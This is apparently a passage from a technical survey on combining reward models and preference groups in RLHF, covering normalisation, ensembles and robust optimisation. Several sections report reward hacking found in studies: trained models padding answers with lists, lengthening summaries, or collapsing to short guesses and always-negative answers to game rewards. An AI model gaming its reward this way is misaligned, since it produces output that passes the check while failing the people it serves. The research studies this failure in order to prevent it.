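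Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They compared the whole population and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated choice, always for the coffee they had rated higher. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the distortion for whichever group fared worst, averaged over many runs.

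| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Most of the improvement over NLHF comes from using the groups, since GLHF without them did little better. In the coffee test, both single-target methods left the worst-off group with a higher distortion than handing out coffees at random. But GLHF beat random coffee by only 0.04. The KL limit may be part of the reason, because it stopped any lottery from giving a single coffee more than about 73% of the probability. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so groups chosen without that knowledge might benefit less.

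### Keeping several reward models

Developers often don't know which groups matter or who gave which label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a method that works without this information in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. It fits a weighted set of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that prefer the first matches the share of annotators who do. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares. If 63% of annotators prefer a response, a single function that ranks it first has an error of 0.37², or about 0.14, on that pair.

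The number of reward functions needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors of those before it. On four public datasets, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single ranking could. That comparison assumes that a single reward model always picks the majority's answer. But a Bradley–Terry model can also predict that 63% of annotators will prefer an answer, so the result applies more to policies that always choose the top-scoring answer than to reward models in general.

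A set of reward functions can match the share of people who prefer each response in a pair without matching anyone's actual ranking. Suppose A and B always choose the response they score higher, so every pair in the running example splits 50:50. Their real rankings, y1 > y3 > y2 for A and y2 > y3 > y1 for B, reproduce those splits, but so do y3 > y1 > y2 and y2 > y1 > y3. In the second set, neither function puts A's favourite, y1, first, and one puts y3 first, which is nobody's favourite.

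Once each function has its own policy, Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use them: showing users several answers, letting users pick the policy that suits them, or drawing a policy at random for each request. Random draws preserve variety across many requests, but they amount to a single policy, the plain mixture from the discussion of averaging. Without a KL penalty, drawing between A's and B's policies gives the sources averages of 5 and 4, while letting users pick gives them 10 and 8. The gain comes from matching answers to people, so several reward models help only if the system can do that.

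Full personalisation extends the matching to individuals. Few users provide enough choices to train an individual reward model, so a typical method represents each user's preferences as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions and estimates the weights from a handful of choices. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation risks narrowing what people read and reinforcing what they already believe. Some researchers have called for limits because of this risk.

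### What has to be the same for everyone

Personalisation works when a response affects only the person who receives it. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for a stranger's home address. Response y1 provides it, y2 refuses, and y3 offers to pass on a message, with the same scores as before. B's users give y1 a zero because they object to anyone getting the address, so giving y1 to A's users and y2 to B's would no longer satisfy both groups. The stranger is also affected, and may not be a user at all.

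Choosing the response by lottery doesn't solve the problem either. Policy-level max-min, without a KL penalty, would provide the address with probability 4/9, so someone who asked five times would have about a 95% chance of getting it. A refusal protects the stranger only if the system refuses reliably and the person asking can't avoid the refusal by claiming to belong to another group.

Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than calibration on highly contested questions. They also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. But that test measures how unpopular a view is, not how harmful it is, and someone has to set the threshold for everyone.

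Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate AI systems to a group of diners splitting up between restaurants instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they dislike. They add that splitting may not work for AI because a national government may need one system that affects all its citizens, separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, and, unlike restaurants, systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact.

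OpenAI has combined customisation with common rules since the early days of ChatGPT. *How should AI systems behave* (2023) proposed letting users customise their AI within limits set by society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command, in which models follow the company's published rules along with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even if some people disagree with the result. OpenAI takes this approach because it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. But someone still has to set the limits on customisation, and people disagree about those too.

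The developer still has to combine A's and B's scores for the request for an address. An equally weighted average favours providing the address, while the response-level minimum favours offering to pass on a message.

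## Whether scores from different sources can be compared

The running example has assumed that A's and B's scores share a zero and a unit, so that a point from A is worth a point from B. Pairwise choices don't guarantee either. Averaging needs only the shared unit, but the worst-case rules need both.

### What choices reveal about scores

The Bradley–Terry formula leaves one constant free for each prompt. Nothing else is free, because the curve σ never takes the same value twice, so the choice probabilities determine every difference between scores exactly. If two score functions r and r′ predict the same choices, then

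r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) depends only on the prompt. Nothing in the data connects A's constant to B's.

The formula fixes a unit, since a one-point lead always means a 73% chance of being chosen, but the unit measures how consistently annotators choose a response rather than how much they value it. In the variant that gives each annotator a reliability b, an annotator's choices reveal only b times the difference in how much they value the two responses. Someone who picks y1 88% of the time has a fitted lead of two points. They could be a careful annotator (b = 4) who values y1 half a point more, or a distracted one (b = 0.1) who values it 20 points more. An AI judge that always makes the same choice between two responses has no best-fitting scores, because a larger lead always fits its choices better, so the size of its scores depends on when training stops.

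Aouad and colleagues make scores comparable by assuming that every user's choices contain the same amount of random noise and that every user scores an "outside option" at zero. They describe users who rarely waver as the ones who care most or are best informed. A developer might want to give extra influence for one of these traits but not the other.

### Moving the zero

Suppose we add a constant c_i to all of source i's scores for a prompt. Every response's weighted average score then changes by the same amount, w_1 c_1 + … + w_K c_K, which cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Averaging with fixed weights therefore gives the same policy whatever the constants are.

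With the minimum, however, adding constants can change which response wins, unless every source's constant is the same. Suppose we add 5 to all of B's scores, which makes them 5, 13 and 9. The lowest scores for the three responses change from 0, 0 and 4 to 5, 0 and 4, so the response-level minimum picks y1 instead of y3. Subtracting 5 instead would make it pick y2. B's choices are identical in all three cases, so the constant is arbitrary, yet it can make any of the three responses win.

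Policy-level max-min has the same problem. If the policy answers y1 with probability p and y2 otherwise, A's average is 10p and B's is now 13 − 8p. The rule chooses the p that makes these equal, which is now 13/18 instead of 4/9. Each point added to B's scores makes B look better off, so the rule does less for B. With ten points added, the policy always answers y1. Averaging over prompts before taking the minimum helps a little, because then only the average of the constants added to each source's scores matters.

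Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write in *Helping or Herding?* that if reward models have different constants, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless".

Under the soft minimum, adding a constant c_i to source i's scores has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight w_i by exp(−c_i/η). With η = 2, adding 5 to B's scores cuts B's weight relative to A's by a factor of about 12. The translation independence axiom that Park and colleagues use to defend this rule doesn't address this problem, because it covers only adding the same constant to every source's scores.

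### Changing the units

Doubling B's scores changes the average as well. The table compares doubling with adding 5, without the KL penalty. Where it gives a probability for y1, the remaining probability is for y2.

| | Original | B plus 5 | B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average picks | y1 | y1 | y2 |
| Response-level minimum picks | y3 | y1 | y3 |
| Policy-level max-min, probability of y1 | 4/9 | 13/18 | 8/13 |
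| Minimax regret, probability of y1 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 5/13 |

Doubling B's scores has the same effect on the average as doubling B's weight, and any factor above 1.25 makes y2 win. Max-min moves the other way, towards the response A scores highest, because B again appears better off. The response-level minimum still selects the same response here, but halving B's scores would lower y3's value from 4 to 2 and so weaken the training signal.

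Adding a constant to one source's scores does not affect minimax regret, because regret is measured from that source's best score. Changing the units still matters. Doubling B's scores doubles the regret under B, so the policy shifts towards y2.

Nash bargaining, which Park and colleagues mention as an alternative, gives the same result however a source's scores are shifted or stretched, because it maximizes the product of the sources' gains over their worst outcomes. For a mixture of y1 and y2 the product is 10p × 8(1 − p), and stretching B's scores changes the 8 but not the maximum at p = 1/2. But this makes each source's worst response the baseline, and a language model's worst response may be gibberish that is irrelevant to the dispute between A and B.

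### Choosing a common zero

Eisenstein and colleagues correct the zero point while training the reward models. For each training pair, they add a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls zero towards the middle of the responses that people compared. This works well for models trained on the same pairs. But if A's annotators compared good answers and B's compared poor ones, a score of zero from A would still mean a better answer than a zero from B. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, don't have arbitrary constants, so they don't need this correction.

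Another option is to subtract the score of a reference response from all of a source's scores for that prompt, which cancels the constant C(x). This makes the value judgement that every source is equally well off with the reference. In the running example, using y3 as the reference leaves the max-min lottery at 4/9, because both sources score y3 at 4. With y2 as the reference, max-min always chooses y2, because B scores both y1 and y3 below it. With y1 as the reference, max-min always chooses y1.

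A developer could defend using the current model's average score as the reference, because max-min would then never leave a source's average score lower than before training. But if the current model already suits A's users, this rule preserves their advantage, because B's score can rise only in ways that don't lower A's. The developer also has to subtract each source's reference score before combining the scores. Park and colleagues subtract the reference policy's average from the combined reward, which is too late to remove differences between sources.

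### Choosing a common unit

The usual repairs for units give these average scores in the running example:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal ranges, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Ranks, with 3 for the best | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of beating y3 | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Giving every source the same range assumes that getting one's favourite instead of one's least favourite option matters equally to everyone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that using the same range is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility just represents the strength of their preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* disputes this and recommends equal variances as the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". It also cites Amartya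 Sen's objection that one could just as symmetrically set each person's worst option to zero and make their utilities add up to one.

Standardising makes y2 the winner because A's scores are more spread out than B's and so shrink more. This method is now common in reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's training signal is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers often add them in their original units before standardising. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises each reward within the group before adding. This gave better results in experiments on tool use, mathematics and coding. But the rewards measured things like correctness and length, so the experiments can't show whether people with different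 values should get equal influence.

Standardising within each prompt also discards the strength of a source's preferences on that prompt. If B's scores were 0, 0.08 and 0.04, they would standardise to the same values as 0, 8 and 4, and y2 would still win. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that when a noisy reward model gives a group of responses nearly equal scores, dividing by the small standard deviation amplifies the noise.

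When there are only two responses, standardising gives them the same score gap for every source that prefers one to the other. Adding the standardised scores is then a weighted majority vote, so it can produce the Condorcet cycles described earlier. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method of this kind can give cyclical advice if it rescales separately for each decision. The paper proposes choosing one scale per source across all the decisions that might arise, which also lets a source have more at stake in some decisions than in others.

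Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, likewise standardize each judge's scores with one mean and one standard deviation. They note that this doesn't remove constants that a judge adds to every score on a particular prompt. Those constants cancel when choosing the response with the highest average, but they inflate measured disagreement, which would distort a variance penalty. A developer who wants a worst-case rule would therefore do better to use one scale per source and a separate reference for each prompt.

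Equal variance doesn't guarantee equal influence either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that correlated rewards still reinforce each other after standardising, so three near-copies of one reward would outweigh a single different reward. The GDPO experiments showed that a model may concentrate on the easiest reward almost regardless of the weights. The suggested remedy is to count the easy reward only when the harder one passes a threshold, which gives the harder one priority.

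Adding a constant to a source's scores or changing their units doesn't affect its ranks, but in the example ranks produce a three-way tie. Using ranks also means treating each step down a source's ranking as equally important. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them, and suggest calibrating each judge against a common target. That works for judges estimating the same quality, but people with different values have no common target. Win probabilities keep some information about how strongly a source prefers one option to another, except when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

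Park and colleagues would instead ask annotators to divide 100% among the possible answers. If the shares follow the Bradley–Terry model's extension to several answers, the logarithm of a share is r_i(x, y) minus log Σ exp(r_i), where the sum runs over the possible answers. When a source has a clear favourite, the subtracted term is close to that source's highest score, so the favourite scores near zero, much as it does with regret.

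### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combined a reference response with a limit on how much high scores count. They replaced each score by

log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref))

and added the results. A response counts as "good" for a source if the source would prefer it to the reference y_ref. If the sources' judgements of a given response are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good for all of them. The transformation is close to a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it, so a high score from one source can't make up for a very low one from another.

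One test of the transformed sum used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. Since it is designed to favor answers that are good on both, the test shows that it achieves its aim, but not that the aim is right for groups of people.

The reference now determines how much each source counts, as the weights did before. Lowering the reference for one source makes that source easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the others. When sources disagree as strongly as in the running example, the method mostly returns whichever response the developer chose as the reference. With y3 as the reference, y3 has a 25% chance of being good for both sources, and the others have less than 2%. With y1 or y2 as the reference, that response has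 the 25% chance instead.

### Comparing one person with another

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of units, such as whether A gains more than B loses from a switch to y1, from comparisons of levels, such as whether B is worse off with y1 than A is with y2. Adding utilities requires only unit comparisons, while maximin requires level comparisons.

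The economist Kenneth Arrow thought all such comparisons were meaningless. The best argument for his view, which the tables illustrate, is that stretching or shifting a person's utilities doesn't change what they would choose, so we can't tell from their choices which scale is correct. Anyone comparing two people's utilities must therefore add a value judgement that doesn't come from those choices.

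Sen proved in 1970 that if utilities measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot be compared between people, no rule for three or more options can meet all of Arrow's conditions. A rule that handles any utilities, ranks the options consistently, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only the utilities of those two must always follow one person's strict preferences, which Arrow's conditions also forbid. Standardising, equal ranges, regret and Nash bargaining avoid this result because each takes its zero or unit from the other responses available, so the ranking of two responses can depend on the others.

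A more constructive reply is to measure all the sources against something outside them. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a common unit as a change that everyone values. For example, if an extra dollar always adds one unit to each person's utility, a gain of five units means the same for everyone. They show that, given such a unit, a planner who meets Arrow's conditions should add up the utilities.

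The running example has a change of this kind. Moving probability from y3 to a mixture of 45% y1 and 55% y2 raises A's average by 0.5 and B's by 0.4 for each unit of probability moved. If each source's scores are measured in units of its own gain from this change, y1 and y2 have equal totals. Mixtures with 42% or 48% y1 would also raise both averages, but using the first to set the units makes y1 the winner, while using the second makes y2 the winner. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units may be available and that choosing between them takes further economic or moral reasons. Harsanyi's weighted sum, the equal-range rule and Nash bargaining are all sums of utilities in different units.

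How hard the choice is depends on what the scores are meant to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to justify for private feelings than for resources or for what people are able to do. A developer could ask annotators to score an answer by how much time it would save or how serious an injury it might cause. B's users might still object that they care about neither when they ask for a warm answer.

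## When the models disagree because some are wrong

How much time an answer saves the panicking user is a question of fact, so if A and B estimate it differently, at least one of them is wrong. In that case, the choice between the average and the minimum depends on which rule leaves fewer mistakes for training to exploit.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of models trained to predict the same thing. In 2023 Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language models. They borrowed a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human annotators. The 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five small reward models on those choices, then optimised a language model against the five models' combined score. In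 a second version they reversed 25% of the gold model's choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The five models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

The simpler of the study's two optimisation methods was best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With N as high as 12,500, ensembles beat a single reward model by up to about 30% on the final gold score, or about 75% when some labels were reversed. The average, the minimum and the variance penalty all prevented reward hacking when the labels were clean. When some labels were reversed, the average eventually led to worse answers as N grew, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

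The other way was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model's parameters. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not lower the final score. With a single reward model, eliminating reward hacking required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the score.

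Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion the same year. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks, and their ensembles were more varied. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing one of 16 summaries, two of the largest models agreed only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, compared with 57% if they shared it.

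The table shows how often the answer chosen by best-of-N sampling beat an answer from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble contains five differently pretrained models, each with 220 million parameters in the small version and 3 billion in the large one.

| | Summaries, small | Summaries, large | Helpfulness, small | Helpfulness, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
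| Average | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble beat the single model. The cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only when small models judged summaries. Variety among the models mattered about as much as the rule. Averaging five large models that shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the summary comparisons, while averaging five that were pretrained separately won 90.0%.

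Averaging did not eliminate reward hacking, though. After reinforcement learning against the averaged ensemble, about half of the helpfulness answers contained a list, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which gave them fewer claims to get wrong. Training against each model alone produced similar changes, so the ensemble had no member that scored these answers low. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models agree on such answers because training has moved the policy far from the data they learned from, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

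### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab analysed this problem in August 2026 by treating each score as the true quality of a response plus an error. Suppose K models have errors with the same variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ (rho). Then

variance of the average's error = s² [1/K + (K − 1)ρ/K]

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the variance falls to s²/K. If all the models make identical errors, ρ is one and averaging achieves nothing. Setting the right-hand side equal to s² divided by some number of independent judges gives the effective number of judges:

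K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another are equivalent to about 1.67 independent models. A hundred such models are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. When Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four real reward models against a fifth, the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

A developer can't rely on disagreement among the models to reveal the problem. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared gap between a model's score and the ensemble's mean, is s²(K − 1)(1 − ρ)/K. This and the variance of the average's error add up to s², so for errors of a given size, the more the models agree, the larger the error that averaging leaves behind. The table below shows the values for five models when s² is 1. Its last column gives the variance of the minimum's error, assuming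 normally distributed errors.

| Correlation | Effective judges | Disagreement | Error of the average | Error of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

This is a problem for the variance penalty, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. The penalty can catch a response that one model misjudges, but it subtracts nothing when all of them misjudge a response in the same way.

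### What the minimum does with a shared error

Split each model's error on a response into a part c that all the models share and a part u_i of its own. Then

min_i r_i = r_true + c + min_i u_i

The minimum, the average, the soft minimum and the variance penalty all preserve the shared part in full, because adding the same amount to every model's score for a response adds that amount to the combined score. A more cautious rule therefore does nothing directly about the lists or the long summaries.

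Taking the minimum can even make shared errors more attractive. Add a fourth response to the running example, a long bulleted list whose true reward is 1 but which A and B both score at 4.5. The average still ranks y1 first, at 5. The minimum ranks the list first, at 4.5, ahead of y3 at 4 and the other two responses at 0. Marking down responses the models disagree on steers training towards those they agree on, including those they are all wrong about.

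The models' separate errors are where the rules differ. The table shows that with normally distributed errors of equal size, the minimum carries more random error than the average but less than a single model. That fits the order of the large models in Eisenstein and colleagues' results. (The minimum's downward bias doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every response.)

The minimum does better than the average when individual models occasionally overrate a response by a large amount. If one model in five scores a response ten points too high and the others are right, the average is two points too high and the minimum is right. The minimum does worse if that model's score is ten points too low, because the minimum is then also ten points too low, while the average is only two points too low. Since optimisation favours responses with high scores, overestimates are usually more dangerous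 than underestimates, and small models or models trained on noisy labels probably make more of them. This may be why the minimum did well in Coste and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels.

A direct comparison by Afrin and Shihab could not show which rule was better. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 problems, compared with 12 for the average and 9 for the best single model. The minimum score also overstated the quality of the selected answers by more than the average score did. Because the model writing the answers was so weak, neither result is much evidence about larger systems.

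### More search finds larger mistakes

Best-of-N sampling picks the answer with the highest score, which tends to be one whose error is high. Suppose the combined score's errors have a mean of zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number t, the largest of N errors, e_max, then satisfies

exp(t × expected e_max) ≤ N exp(t²v/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of (log N)/t + tv/2. The limit is lowest when t = √(2 log N / v), so

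expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ √(2v log N)

The same argument limits how much quality the search loses. The chosen answer scored at least as high as the truly best one, so its quality can fall short by no more than the difference between their errors. On average that shortfall is at most 2√(2v log N). Afrin and Shihab prove both results, ignoring any constant that a model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt.

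The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by 41%. But averaging more models can lower the limit only so far when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models has v = 0.5, which gives the same limit with 256 candidates as one model has with 16. In 120 simulated settings, the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit, so the formula is better for comparing ensembles than for predicting how much harm search will do.

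The limits are harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to best-of-N sampling. They still hold if the search adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay as well behaved after each adaptation. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they don't, since the policy moves towards answers the models weren't trained on.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak KL penalty in training magnifies a reward model's mistakes. Overrating a response by two points multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by 2.7 when the penalty's weight, β, is 2, and by about 55 when β is 0.5.

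They also prove a convergence theorem for averaged ensembles. It assumes that the n reward models are drawn independently, that their scores are bounded, and that each response's score is right on average. If a policy is trained on the models' mean score, the expected gap between its true reward and that of the best policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the gap. The proof shows that the gap is at most a constant times the typical error of the mean score under the reference policy, and that error falls as 1/√n because the mean averages n independent, unbiased estimates.

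This is an advantage of averaging over taking the minimum, which has no such guarantee because its downward bias grows as models are added. But the theorem applies only when scores are right on average, so it doesn't cover errors that the models share. Five training runs on the same data can be statistically independent and still share an error. If a typical run learns to overrate lists, the average of many runs will converge on a reward that overrates lists. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave that kind of systematic bias to future work.

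### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose every reward model scores list-formatted answers two points higher than similar answers in prose. The scores would be the same whether people really value lists that much or the models all overrate them by two points.

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof of this. Suppose h is any function of the response that averages zero. If we add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error, the scores and the disagreements between models stay the same, but the shared error changes. No calculation that uses only the models' scores can therefore determine which version is true, however many models there are. This applies to the average, the minimum and every rule between them.

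The developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or a test with a known answer. If that measure is a stronger AI judge, any error the judge makes appears in the estimated error of every model in the ensemble, so it looks exactly like an error the models share. One remedy is to use two outside judges whose mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the models' mistakes. The developer subtracts each judge's ratings from the models' scores separately, then computes the covariance between the two sets of differences. The judges' mistakes cancel out, leaving the covariance of the models' own errors.

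Finding two such judges is difficult. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models therefore tended to rank answers in opposite orders on the prompts where a developer would most need a second opinion. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, their procedure for certifying a limit on the error gave no useful limit, and they estimate that getting one would take around 100,000 pairs.

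### Guarding against value or against regret

A developer with only one reward model can still prepare for its mistakes by considering other models close to it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) lets an opponent change the learned scores for each prompt, as long as the absolute values of the changes add up to no more than a budget δ, so the possible rewards form a ball around the one model. Taking the minimum over several models considers only scores that at least one of those models actually gives.

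If the aim is the highest worst-case value, the opponent's best move is to spend the whole budget lowering the score of the response the policy uses most. The worst-case value is therefore

(average of r(y) over responses drawn from π) − δ × (highest probability that π gives any response)

If the aim is the lowest worst-case regret, the opponent instead raises the score of a response that the policy neglects. The worst-case regret is

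δ + max over y of [r(y) − δπ(y)] − (average of r(y) over responses drawn from π)

The average scores in the running example, 5, 4 and 4, can serve as the single learned model, with δ set to 3. Maximising worst-case value spreads the probability equally over the three responses, because the penalty on the most likely response outweighs y1's one-point lead. Minimising worst-case regret also hedges, but it uses the learned ranking, giving y1 a probability of 56% and the other two 22% each.

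The paper proves that if the learned model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy gets at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy. This advantage can disappear if the ranking is wrong. For example, if the true scores are 2, 4 and 4, which are within the budget, the regret policy averages 2.89 and the equal split averages 3.33.

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so the training method samples a group of responses and adds a bonus to the reward of those that the reward model rates highly but the policy rarely produces. The opponent's budget grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable there.

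The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model agreed with a larger, separate evaluator on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives each method's highest gain in the evaluator's score during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gain |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a growing budget | 1.43 |
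| GRPO, no special protection | 1.27 |
| PPO, no special protection | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the whole bonus on one response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| BSPO, discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| InfoRM, an information-theoretic reward model | 0.87 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The worst-case value method did worse than no protection, although it used the same information about the budget as the regret method. It was too pessimistic, because penalising any response the policy favours also penalises the good ones, and the policy then loses improvements that the reward model had identified correctly. BSPO, which is pessimistic about responses unlike those in the data, also did worse than plain GRPO.

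The ensembles' low scores are surprising after the 2023 results. Part of the reason may be that the table reports each method's peak, whereas Coste and colleagues measured performance at the end of optimisation, when a single reward model had often passed its best point. A peak score doesn't reflect whether a method prevents that decline, and a developer can achieve it only by stopping training at the right moment. The researchers behind the table also used the evaluator to set the initial budget and tune the regret method, so that method's lead of 0.16 over GRPO might be smaller for a developer without such an evaluator. The experiment's worst case was taken over a ball around one model, so the result of 0.79 does not show how a minimum over several models would have performed.

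### When one reward is easier to earn

A reward can measure its own target perfectly and still be a poor guide to what the developer wants. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with two binary (0 or 1) rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. Some correct solutions are that short, so the two rewards do not contradict each other.

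The table shows results on new problems for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. "Solved" means at least one of four attempts was correct. The "gated" rule is the researchers' own proposal.

| Training reward | 1.7B: solved | tokens | correct and short | 4B: solved | tokens | correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0% | 479 | 0.6% | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
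| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 4.3% | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two | 13.8% | 9 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 9 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated | 45.3% | 220 | 16.4% | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Under both the sum and the minimum, the models stopped solving problems and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. Giving a model four attempts at a problem instead of one raised its success rate only slightly, so it must have been making nearly the same guess each time.

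Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, why this happens when the rewards are summed. For example, a guess might always be short and be correct 10% of the time, while a worked solution might be correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. Adding the two rewards gives the guess 1.1 points on average and the solution 1.01. In their model, as long as a worked solution sometimes fails, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning only one of them will drive training towards the easier reward, regardless of the starting policy.

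The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, so the reason the minimum failed has to come from the data. With rewards of 0 and 1, the minimum is 1 only for an answer that is both correct and short. A correct solution that is too long, at 300 tokens, gets 0, just like a wrong one. The starting models produced correct, short answers only 0.6% and 0.3% of the time. If training sampled eight answers per problem at those rates, fewer than one group in twenty would contain a rewarded answer, and the model would learn nothing from the rest.

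A nine-token guess is always short, so it earns the reward whenever it is right. By the end of training, the smaller model's guesses were right 12.5% of the time and the larger model's 20.5%. The models trained only on correctness gave answers that were both correct and short 4.3% and 11.8% of the time. Guessing therefore scored higher on the minimum than solving problems at the usual length.

Guessing was still not the best available policy, even when scored by the minimum. The gated rule gives 0 for a wrong answer, a half for a correct but long one and 1 for a correct and short one, and models trained on it were correct and short more often than those trained on the minimum. A likely explanation is that the gated rule lets a model learn to solve problems before it learns to be brief. The minimum gives no reward for that intermediate step, so training settled on guessing, which it found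 first.

The researchers also tried a clearly flawed second reward, which they gave whenever the final answer was negative. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, both models learned to give negative answers almost every time and solved 2.6% and 4.1% of problems. When trained on the minimum, the smaller model solved 38.7%, but the larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time and solved only 5.1%.

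Giving the second reward less weight didn't work reliably. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, the larger model solved 61.6% of problems and the smaller one 4.0%. GRPO's standardisation is part of the reason. If no sampled answer to a hard problem is correct, the only rewards in the group are 0 and 0.1, and standardising them makes the 0.1 count as much as a full point would. Standardising each reward separately before adding them led to the same collapse. In the brevity experiment, adding a KL penalty didn't make the summed reward work either. The model still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and barely learned with a coefficient of 1.

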